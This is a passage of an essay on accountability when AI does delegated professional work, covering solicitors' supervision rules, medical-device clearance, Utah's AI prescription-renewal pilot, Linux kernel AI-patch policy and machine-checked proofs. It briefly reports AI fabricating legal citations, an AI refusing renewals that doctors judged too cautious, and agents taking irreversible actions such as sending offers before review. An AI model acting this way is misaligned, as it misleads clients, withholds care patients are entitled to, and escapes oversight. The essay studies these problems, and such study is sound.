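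In one of the guidance's fictional case studies, six paralegals at a conveyancing firm use a detailed template to advise clients on leases from one housing developer. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template, and the paralegals don't realise that they also need to read the leases. The supervising partner answers their questions but has never taught them how to use the template properly and never samples the letters they send out. The mistake goes unnoticed for more than five years, and a tribunal fines the firm £15,000. Checking the letters only against the template would not have revealed the mistake, because the template was out of date.

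A better example is a firm that handles small injury claims after road accidents, where one solicitor is responsible for the work of three legal executives and five paralegals. The solicitor writes the standard documents, audits the work and reviews figures on settlements and complaints. The staff do most of the work, and may draft letters to medical experts and summarise their reports. But the solicitor decides whether each report is adequate and supports the claim, because the case depends on that judgement.

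The SRA will consider action if an unauthorised person is in practice making substantive decisions, setting strategy or dealing with the court as though responsible for the case. This restores some of what the High Court's test had covered. A solicitor may delegate any number of tasks, but one who also gives up these decisions will struggle to show that they directed the case. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* similarly advises firms to keep records showing that authorised people take responsibility for key formal steps and strategic decisions.

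### Can software stand where the paralegal stood?

*Mazur* was about people, and the Court of Appeal's summary doesn't mention AI, but the SRA's guidance does. It requires appropriate human review and professional judgement for AI-produced work, and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from August, adds that AI has no legal personality and that solicitors remain accountable however they prepared their work. It also warns that supervisors may be in breach if a junior's false citations reach the court without adequate review.

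The argument for treating software like the paralegal follows from the Court of Appeal's distinction. If being in charge of litigation means directing it and being responsible for it, it shouldn't matter who or what performs the tasks. Software is in one way an easier case than a paralegal because it can't assume responsibility, which *Ndole* requires of anyone who carries on litigation. When a solicitor uses a drafting program, only the solicitor, or possibly the company that runs the program, could be carrying on the litigation.

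But paralegals at a regulated firm also answer to the regulator themselves, and they risk prosecution if the supervision is a sham. The SRA tells them to raise problems early, admit when they lack capacity and stay within their instructions, and it expects supervisors to discuss the work with them directly. A paralegal who is unsure about a limitation date therefore has good reason to ask. An AI system may flag its uncertainty, but it has no career to protect, and it may present an invented case as confidently as a real one. People can also acquire the authority they lack, while AI systems have no equivalent route. According to Legal Futures, 1,094 chartered legal executives had obtained their own litigation rights by 18 May 2026 and no longer needed supervision for this work.

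The sham test is also harder to apply to AI. Suppose a solicitor lets an AI system choose the strategy and issue the claims, and approves everything without reading it. If a paralegal had done the same work, the court could ask whether the paralegal was really acting for the solicitor, and could convict if not. With software, it is unclear who would have committed the offence, because the solicitor is authorised and the software is not a person. The supplier might be liable if it had effectively run the cases, but no English court has settled this. An arrangement that would be criminal with human staff might therefore be only a disciplinary matter with AI.

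Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer's duty* (2026) examines what happens when lawyers remain responsible for judgements they may no longer have reasoned through themselves. Making one person accountable doesn't directly resolve this problem. The client knows whom to blame, but that person may not have been able to review the work well enough to catch the mistake. The SRA's supervision rules are meant to close this gap by requiring supervisors to oversee the work as well as accept responsibility for it. I think the rule for who is accountable can stay the same when software replaces a paralegal, but firms can't simply supervise software the way they supervised paralegals.

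The principle also works less well for evidence than for legal argument, because a solicitor can vouch for a submission but not for what a witness remembers. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, recommended that people declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports. This would bring the lawyers' approach to evidence closer to the publishers'.

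### How much checking American lawyers owe

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of professional conduct, which states adopt in their own versions. In July 2024, its ethics committee applied the model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, managers at a firm must set clear policies on AI, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff meet their professional obligations when using it. The opinion relies partly on the rule about help from nonlawyers. In 2012, the ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in that rule's title, which makes the rule easier to apply to software.

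Under the opinion, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. The opinion also allows less checking of a tool designed for legal work if the lawyer's experience with it provides a reasonable basis for relying on it. But lawyers must not leave AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that requires a lawyer's personal judgement.

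Lighter checking of familiar tools is open to dispute. Its supporters can point out that supervisors also check experienced people less, and that the SRA expects a trainee's work to need more checking than that of someone with a long record of doing similar work well. However, a supplier can change the model behind a product without changing its name, and a tool that handles standard leases well may fail on an unusual one. Testing the tool on the documents in question, as the lawyer does in the contract example, addresses these problems better than relying on past experience with it.

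If a lawyer checks 50 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean about 60 faulty summaries in a set of 1,000 contracts. This may be acceptable when the lawyer wants an overview, but not if a single missed clause could make a merger fail.

In its first guidance on generative AI, from November 2023, the State Bar of California put more weight on review. It told lawyers to critically review, validate and correct what AI produces, and not to delegate their professional judgement to it. The bar revised its guidance in May 2026, when AI agents had become a pressing concern. Checking only the finished product is riskier with agents, because an agent with access to email or a court's filing system may act before the lawyer sees anything. Unlike a bad draft, which the lawyer can correct,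 a settlement offer that an agent has already sent may be impossible to take back.

### Law firms built around AI

Some firms now use AI to deliver most of their service. The best-known English example is Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover small debts through the courts. In a set of case studies, the UK government describes it as AI-enabled but supervised by a regulated solicitor, who remains fully accountable for the service. The firm worked out with the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) how to build the regulator's core requirements into its system, and the SRA agreed arrangements for monitoring how the system performs.

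When the SRA announced Garfield's authorisation in May 2025, it said the system would take a step only with the client's approval. It also barred the system from proposing case law, because it might invent cases. Although the client must approve each step, the solicitor is accountable for the system's output. Client approval prevents the system from suing someone against the client's wishes, but it is a weak check on legal quality, since a plumber with an unpaid invoice can't be expected to know whether the particulars of claim are sound.

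The solicitor has to provide that check, and under the SRA's guidance could do so partly by sampling if the work is standardised and low-risk. Small debt claims suit this approach because they are similar and a mistake costs relatively little. Mistakes in house purchases are more serious, and Legal Futures has reported on AI-based conveyancing firms such as Keith and Farringdon. Such a firm could repeat the mistake in the SRA's case study and send out far more letters before anyone noticed.

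## Medicine and the view that each task needs its own authorisation

The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law as a firm and left a solicitor accountable for whatever its software produced. Medical regulators examine the software itself, and a company usually needs permission to sell a medical device for a particular task. Any task the permission doesn't cover stays with the clinician. Under a similar rule, the analyst with the insulation report would need one approved tool for the literature search and another for the pooled estimate. If no regulator had approved a tool for drawing conclusions, the analyst would have to draw them unaided.

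### Clearance for a stated use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. The manufacturer has to state the intended use, which covers what the device does, which patients it is for and who will use it. The FDA then judges the evidence against that statement.

The FDA distinguishes several uses of software that reads medical images. Triage software alerts radiologists to scans that may be urgent, such as those with a suspected brain bleed, so they can read those first. Under the federal regulation, it does not point to a spot in the image or remove a scan from the queue. Detection software marks suspicious areas, and diagnostic software assesses, for example, how likely a lump is to be cancer. One algorithm might be able to do all three, but a company with clearance only for triage can't market it for diagnosis.

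A few devices make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and gave a correct negative result to about 90% of the others. The authorisation doesn't cover glaucoma, so someone else has to check for it.

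A stated use gives clinicians a clear account of what the tool does and a measured error rate for that task, both of which the analyst lacked. But many tools never go through this process. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) describes FDA guidance from January 2026 that relaxed the requirements for software that supports clinical decisions. Many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA review.

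### A scale of autonomy

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, publishes the codes that doctors use for billing. Since 2022 the codes have come with a scale for AI. *Assistive* software detects relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions. *Augmentative* software analyses or measures data to produce something clinically meaningful. A doctor must interpret the output of both. *Autonomous* software draws its own conclusions, at one of three levels. At level I, its proposals take effect only if a doctor acts on them. At level II, it initiates a diagnosis or treatment but gives the doctor an opportunity to override it. At level III, it goes ahead unless a doctor steps in to contest the decision.

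| System | What AI does | What the clinician keeps | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note-writing scribe | Turns the conversation with a patient into a draft note | Corrects and signs the note | Closest to assistive |
| Second reader of mammograms | Gives its own assessment of each mammogram | Reads the mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman | Augmentative |
| Autonomous test for diabetic eye disease | Decides whether the photographs show disease | Refers and treats the patient | Autonomous, level I |

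The scribe fits least well, because the AMA designed the scale for medical services and much of a scribe's work is clerical. Vendors generally sell scribes without FDA clearance, since US law doesn't treat administrative software as a medical device. However, a scribe that also proposes a diagnosis for the note does augmentative work, even though the doctor still signs the note in the same place.

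### A division of labour tested as a whole

A hospital can't tell from a tool's place on the scale whether clinicians work well with it. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested radiologists and software together. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The radiologists, not the software, decided which women to recall for further tests.

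*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January. The trial randomised 105,934 women, and its main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The cancer and workload figures below come from the trial's earlier publications.

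| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. The effect on interval cancers is less certain. ecancer reported that AI reduced them by 12%, but with about 80 to 90 cases in each group, the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported reading was no worse than the standard method.

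MASAI is good evidence for delegating part of a task, but it can't separate the effect of the software's sorting from that of the marks it showed radiologists. The sorting went beyond what American triage software may do, because it removed the second reader from most mammograms. The result for these women depended on one radiologist, who could also see the software's assessment. The trial took place in one Swedish region with one AI system, so a hospital that changes the software or employs less experienced radiologists can't assume the same results. It also doesn't show whether radiologists will keep their skills after years of working this way.

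### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can take over a whole step from doctors. Since January 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions. The law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but a state office can waive rules for companies that want to test AI products. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, authorises the system to renew listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new drug or change a treatment, and the waiver covers none of Doctronic's other services.

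The list contains about 190 drugs, including birth control, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injectables. Patients pay $4. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send the renewal to a pharmacy or transfer the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

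The state planned to reduce human review in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Deseret News (2026) reports that the system must complete at least 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes before this phase ends. Accounts of the second phase differ. Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says doctors will review the next 1,000 cases afterwards, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample. In the third phase, doctors would review only random samples. On the AMA's scale, the same software would move from proposing renewals that a doctor must approve to issuing them by itself.

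Progress has been slow. In Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the physician Azra Bihorac cites company data, obtained by journalists, showing that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600. The first phase covers nine classes of 250 renewals each, or 2,250 in total. If only completed renewals count, it would take almost three years at this rate. The agreement lasts one year and can be extended once, by up to a year.

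In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these agreed 91% of the time. Doctronic cites a figure of 97%, which generously counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. However, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, notes that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious. The company says it can tune the system to approve more, but that would make it somewhat different from the system the doctors reviewed.

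At the launch, Doctronic gave an even higher figure, telling Fortune (2026) that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. In the company's proposal to the state, that number is how often treatment plans agreed in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which Doctronic's founders co-wrote. Diagnoses agreed in only 81% of the consultations. The 99.2% figure is little evidence of how well the system renews a blood pressure drug for someone whose health may have changed since a doctor prescribed it. Requiring evidence for each task is supposed to prevent results from one task being used to justify another.

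In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the programme, which they said it had approved without consulting them. In PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, the board's chair, Alan Smith, says he often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. He was particularly concerned about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. Other drugs on the list require blood tests. In a JAMA Internal Medicine article that Nonalgorithmic discusses, researchers point out that public documents don't show that the system can see test results or doctors' notes. If it can't see test results, it can't refer a patient to a doctor because of them.

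State officials defended the pilot in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointing out that a doctor still approved every renewal and that the AI must pass complex cases to a doctor. Doctronic's proposal adds that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, considers most of the drugs low-risk and thinks the pilot deserves thoughtful analysis.

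Much of this dispute is about what the task includes. If renewing a prescription only means confirming that nothing has changed, a chatbot that asks good questions may do it more thoroughly than a busy doctor. But Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article by Mello, notes that doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems. The agreement lets the AI renew prescriptions but doesn't assign the check-up to anyone. A regulator that authorises tasks one at a time can easily miss work that people do in passing and no one has listed.

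### Who answers for a renewal

Each renewal still names a prescriber, but under the agreement Utah won't discipline a clinician whose only role is to be that named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. This matters little in the first phase, because a doctor reviews each request. In the later phases, the named prescriber could be someone who never saw the request. Utah has approved this arrangement in advance, although English law would probably treat a similar one between a solicitor and a paralegal as a sham.

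Doctronic told Fortune that its malpractice insurance covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. The agreement also preserves patients' right to sue. But the researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine found that the company's terms of service deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. They list five parties who could bear responsibility: the developer, a doctor who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says that courts haven't decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. The state's slides list clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

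The American Medical Association devoted a 2026 report, *AI and the Practice of Medicine*, to doctors' responsibility and accountability for patient care. In a separate policy adopted in June 2026, it said that AI should be an assistive tool and not make decisions autonomously (Physicians Practice, 2026). The association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* adds that decision-support tools should give doctors information they can understand, evaluate and trust. This would help meet the condition that whoever signs off on the work can judge it.

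AMA policy since 2019 has been that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for the systems' failures and must accept it, for example by carrying insurance. This would make the party that controls the software responsible, which seems fairer than blaming a doctor who was never involved. Doctronic's insurance fits this policy, but terms that limit what patients can claim fit it much less well.

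### Who authorises the sequence

Several AI tools may be used in the same patient's care. Suppose someone who takes a blood thinner mentions unusual bruising at an appointment, and an AI scribe leaves it out of the note. The doctor, in a hurry, signs the note. Decision-support software processes it and finds no reason to change the treatment. Months later, a renewal system finds a valid prescription, asks some standard questions and renews it. The last two tools may have worked as their makers intended, but they relied on a note that left out the bruising. A trial of either tool with accurate notes wouldn't have revealed the problem.

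In general, no authorisation covers such a sequence. The FDA authorises products and doesn't regulate how doctors practise, so a hospital can connect separately cleared tools without asking the agency. If a company sells the combination as one product, the FDA can examine how its functions affect one another. European law similarly requires a company that combines approved devices and sells them as a system to declare that it has checked their compatibility, although compatible tools can still be bad for patients. This rule doesn't apply to a hospital that connects tools it has bought, because the hospital isn't selling a system.

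Gerke, Babic and colleagues criticised this approach in a 2020 article, *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software as medical device*. They argued that regulators should assess the whole system in which software operates, including the people who use it, because that system affects how well the software performs. They acknowledged that this would be difficult for agencies whose job is to regulate products.

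In the Utah pilot, it is unclear whether one regulator is responsible for even the single step. Doctronic regards prescribing as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. An article in the New England Journal of Medicine, quoted by Public Citizen, argues that the chatbot should probably count as a medical device, which would put it under the FDA. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

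Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told the Associated Press that the system could also order tests and analyse the results, allowing doctors to manage thousands more patients. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with three other companies, and the state has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. If Utah approved testing, interpretation and renewal separately, AI could handle a patient's routine care from start to finish without anyone having approved the whole process. Mello has warned about such scope creep.

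One of the long-term alternatives in the state's slides is to license AI somewhat as states license doctors, with training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" under state supervision and continued enforcement afterwards. This would move away from authorising each task. A medical licence lets a doctor take a history, order a test and prescribe, and makes the same person answerable for how these fit together. An AI system with such a licence could cover the whole sequence, but it couldn't face the consequences as a doctor does, so the state would still have to decide who would face them.

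The state could also require evidence from structured trials, as MASAI provided for mammography. Trials can test a whole pathway, but they are slow. MASAI began in 2021, and its final results didn't appear until 2026, by which time many hospitals had newer software. Researchers also can't run a trial for every combination of tools, since ten tools can form 45 pairs. They could reserve large trials for pathways that remove a human check, and have hospitals monitor the others for harm.

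England already assigns some of this work to the hospital. Under an NHS safety standard, an organisation that introduces a health IT system must assess the risks in its own setting, and a registered clinician must approve the assessment. That clinician can consider how a scribe's mistakes might affect the tools that read its notes, which a regulator reviewing only the scribe would not see. But the assessment covers only what the hospital treats as one system. If the hospital buys the scribe one year and the renewal software the next, the first assessment won't cover the renewal software unless someone thinks to reopen it.

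## Software engineering and the view that only checkable tasks should be delegated

Medical regulators decide in advance which tasks a tool may perform. Programmers rarely need such permission, so they depend more on checking the tool's work. Long before AI could write code, they were testing code, reviewing each other's work and recording who added what to the product. Many of them apply the same approach to AI and think people may delegate a task of any size, as long as someone can check the result. By this rule, the analyst with the insulation report could delegate the arithmetic without much worry, but not the literature search.

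### From a line to a project

The smallest task programmers delegate to AI is finishing a line of code. The tool suggests an ending, which the programmer accepts or ignores. The next is writing a function, a short named piece of code that does one job, such as converting a date. A larger task is writing a patch or pull request, a proposed set of edits, perhaps across a dozen files, that fixes a bug or adds a feature. The largest is a whole project, for which an AI agent receives a description and returns a working program.

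*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a scale based on the role left to the user. An operator directs every step, and a collaborator shares the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads, an approver is asked only about risky or blocked steps, and an observer can do little more than switch the agent off. The scale covers agents of all kinds, but it fits coding fairly well:

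| Unit | What the programmer usually does | Role on the scale | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of a line | Accepts or ignores each suggestion | Operator | Reading it |
| Function | Describes the job and edits the code | Operator or collaborator | Reading it and running a few tests |
| Proposed change | Sets the goal and answers questions | Consultant or approver | All the project's tests, plus code review |
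| Whole project | Describes the product and approves risky steps | Approver or observer | Tests of the whole program and trial use |

Delegating a larger task doesn't always mean giving the AI more autonomy. A programmer can build an entire program with an agent while discussing every decision, or let an agent rename files unattended. Someone who accepts two hundred suggested lines without reading them has less control than someone who delegates a whole feature and tests it thoroughly.

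### How each change gets an owner

A test runs the code on an input with a known answer and checks whether the output matches. Projects collect thousands of tests and rerun them after every change, so developers quickly find out when a new feature breaks an old one. But tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and if the same agent writes both the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can make both wrong.

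In code review, a second person reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the project. The reviewer can ask why the author chose this approach, demand more tests or refuse the change. Version control software such as Git then stores the change as a "commit", with the names of the person who wrote it and the person who added it. Years later, anyone who finds a faulty line can look up both names. Developers can usually undo the commit, but doing so won't restore a database that the code has deleted.

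These practices come close to meeting the three conditions for meaningful accountability. The commit shows what changed, the tests and the review help people judge the change, and the reviewer can block it. But an ordinary commit doesn't show which parts a programmer delegated, and a reviewer can approve a change without understanding it.

### The Linux kernel's rules on AI patches

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers and all Android phones. Contributors email patches to maintainers, who each look after part of the kernel and pass on what they accept, eventually to Linus Torvalds, who started the project. Every patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. According to *Sign your work*, the project's explanation of this line, contributors use it to certify that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to pass it on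 as open source. That certification concerns legal rights, so a contributor could truthfully sign a patch that crashes computers.

AI made this gap more serious. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that the maintainers agreed at a summit in late 2025 that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. The resulting rules, in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, arrived with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. They forbid AI agents to add the Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify a patch. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, ensure that it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. For AI-assisted patches, a sign-off now involves a duty to read the code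 as well as a claim about rights.

The current Linux kernel documentation also contains a procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs. Unless the bug is trivial, the assistant must try to write a small program that triggers it, and must stop if the bug isn't real. It then writes a fix, builds the kernel and tests the fix, dropping it if it doesn't work. The assistant must disclose anything it couldn't test. It must never send anything itself, so a person always decides whether to send a report. The maintainers say they waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. One reviewer has given up memory management duties over the volume of poor AI patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

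Labeling AI's help proved harder than assigning responsibility for it. The April rules asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and the model version. In July, Christian Brauner (2026), a kernel maintainer, shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the names were free advertising for companies and gave reviewers almost no useful information. Another developer wanted the line to show how much AI had done. The examples quoted in Brauner's reply ranged from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner preferred to drop the general rule and let each part of the kernel set its own.

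The developer Jeff Layton then proposed abolishing the line because not everyone used it and nobody was sure what the information was for. Another developer defended it because it let reviewers start a conversation about AI use and point people who misbehaved to the rules. David Hildenbrand (2026), who reviews patches, replied that it helped only a little in daily work. Hildenbrand couldn't tell whether contributors who omitted the line had used AI, or how those who included it had used AI. Laurent Pinchart (2026) pointed out that a separate document still asked contributors to disclose their use of such tools. That document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, justifies disclosure on the grounds that reviewers' time is scarce.

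Few contributors complied. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, counted 706 tagged commits in an early version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and wanted the project to enforce the rule or drop it. *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (Linuxiac, 2026) reports that by October the share had reached about 10% of 18,533 commits in the next version, though developers believed that real use was much higher. Many contributors hadn't heard of the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. Torvalds dismissed rules about tools, sarcastically suggesting a ban on compilers so that programmers could prove they understood their code. He thought contributors should do their best and understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

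By early November the rules no longer mentioned the line. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical post on a personal blog, maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in its cover letter rather than in the permanent record. The blogger objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. This is a loss, although a record that probably omitted most users of AI would have been a poor basis for counting AI's mistakes.

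The kernel's experience gives reason to doubt that itemised disclosure would work. Most contributors would not provide even a one-word declaration, which was already too vague to help reviewers. This experience is less relevant to journals, which can refuse to process a manuscript until the authors fill in a form.

### A project that refuses AI-generated code

Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put the Onus on Humans* (2026) reports that NetBSD, another free operating system, has banned code "tainted" by AI. The project's commit guidelines presume that code from a language model is tainted, meaning that its licence may not allow NetBSD to distribute it. Developers may not commit it without written approval from the core team. The worry is that a model trained on other people's programs may reproduce parts of them, along with licence obligations that NetBSD doesn't want to impose on its users.

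NetBSD's ban on generated code follows from the principle of delegating only what someone can check. A test can show that a function sorts a list correctly, but no test shows whether the model copied the function from a program with an incompatible licence. The Linux kernel's maintainers face the same uncertainty and leave it to the person who signs off on the code, who usually has no better way of finding out. NetBSD's policy is more cautious about the law, but it also excludes harmless code, and the project can enforce it only if contributors are honest. The Mesa graphics project allows generated code but requires contributors to understand what they submit.

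### Splitting a task until someone can check it

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Google DeepMind framework, turns programmers' habit of delegating only checkable tasks into a general theory. Its first rule, contract-first decomposition, is that the delegator must know how to verify a task's result precisely before delegating it. The "contract" is the agreement, made before the work starts, on what will count as finished. If the result would be too subjective or complex to verify, or if verifying it would take too many resources, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

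Contract-first decomposition reverses the usual order by letting the available checks determine how a task is split. The insulation analyst instead split the report into the customary stages of search, analysis, drafting and checking, and only afterwards looked for something to check in each. Tomašev and colleagues also want the delegator to compare several ways of splitting a task, estimate the cost and chance of success of each, and mark the parts that need human judgement. They exempt small, routine tasks because splitting adds overhead. They warn that overseers who receive too many approval requests may start approving by habit.

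The second rule covers delegation chains, such as when A delegates a task to B and B delegates part of it to C. A has no agreement with C and may not know that C exists, so B must verify C's work and answer to A for all of it. When B delivers, it includes signed evidence that C's part passed its checks. A verifies B's own work, and then verifies that B checked C's work properly. If C's mistake causes a loss, A claims from B, and B can claim from C. The English solicitor who answers for a paralegal's work is in B's position.

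The arrangement saves A from inspecting everyone further down, but A depends on B's ability to check. Tomašev and colleagues suggest an independent body could certify B's monitoring. Even so, a chain with ten links would leave the person at the top relying on reports about reports. Tomašev and colleagues also worry about agents that pass on any request that breaks no explicit rule, because a slight misunderstanding can then spread down the whole chain.

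Their third rule, the liability firebreak, is meant for delegation chains too long for the user to follow. At a point fixed in advance, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human for new authority. A permanent record of who delegated what to whom would let investigators reconstruct the chain later.

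Today's AI agents have no legal personality, so a company would have to take responsibility under the first option. The kernel's ban on AI assistants sending anything themselves is a simple firebreak that leaves only the second option. The three rules are still a design that Tomašev and colleagues have not tested on working agents.

### One request under the three rules

A developer at the housing ministry might ask a coding agent to build a web page where households can apply for an insulation grant and see how much they would receive.

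Nobody can verify "a good application page", so the agent splits the request. One part calculates the grant, and its code has to match all sixty worked examples supplied by officials. Another part stores the applications, which the agent can check by submitting invented ones and reading them back. The page also has to explain the rules. A program can confirm that the text mentions every condition, but it can't tell whether applicants will understand it. The agent marks that part for the developer, who tests the page with several people.

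The agent delegates address-finding to another company's specialised agent. It tests the results on five hundred homes the ministry already has on file and passes the evidence to the developer. Some months later, the address service confuses flats in the same building, and several households receive too little. The ministry complains to the first agent's supplier, which can't excuse itself by blaming the address company, although it may recover its losses from that company.

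The firebreak applies while the agents are still building the page. The address agent wants to send applicants' names to a fourth service to improve its matches. The first agent's supplier could accept full liability for what happens to the names, but money would be a poor remedy because nobody can recall personal data once it has left. The first agent therefore stops and asks the developer, who refuses, so the address agent has to work without names.

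The developer now knows who did what, has evidence for most of it, and has made the one decision that nobody could have reversed. The developer is in a much better position than the insulation analyst, but that position still depends on the sixty examples. If none of them involves a home with two owners, the code can pass every test and still miscalculate the grant for every such home.

### Machine-checked proof

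A mathematical proof can cover every possible case, including those nobody thought to test. Proof-checking languages such as Lean allow people and AI systems to write proofs that a computer checks step by step. The checking program is small and rarely changes. A reader who trusts it needs to understand the statement being proved, but not the proof itself, which may run to thousands of pages. This makes proof the extreme case of the programmers' view. People can delegate an enormous task in one piece to an AI system they have no reason to trust, because a wrong proof will fail the check.

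Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. For some libraries, Claude first fixed bugs it had found. Because other programs reuse a library's code, one proof can benefit many products.

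The proved statements are narrower than the word "verified" might suggest. One proof that Anthropic describes, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing could establish far less, since no one can run every input. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Someone has to decide whether a guarantee with these limits is the one users need.

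Mathematicians face the same question. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), in The New York Times, reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in work released on 26 October 2026. The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Solving the puzzle means finding out whether all the conditions in a list, each with three parts, can hold at once. Under the hypothesis, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

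The Lean check removed the need to search the argument for gaps, but it couldn't confirm that the statement in Lean meant what computer scientists mean by the hypothesis. That statement depends on definitions of an algorithm and its running time. A careless definition that let a single step do unlimited work would make the theorem easy to prove and worthless. Readers also have to know that the result is about how the solving time grows as puzzles become very large, so it doesn't show that any program in use today can run faster.

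When software checks a proof, a person has to read only the statement being proved, not the argument for it. This is usually much less work because the statement is shorter, but reading it takes skill. The developer at the ministry could ask for a proof that no household above the income limit ever receives a grant. The checker would accept the proof whether the code used income before or after tax, and only someone who knew the law would notice if the developer had chosen the wrong definition.

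### Work that doesn't split into checkable parts

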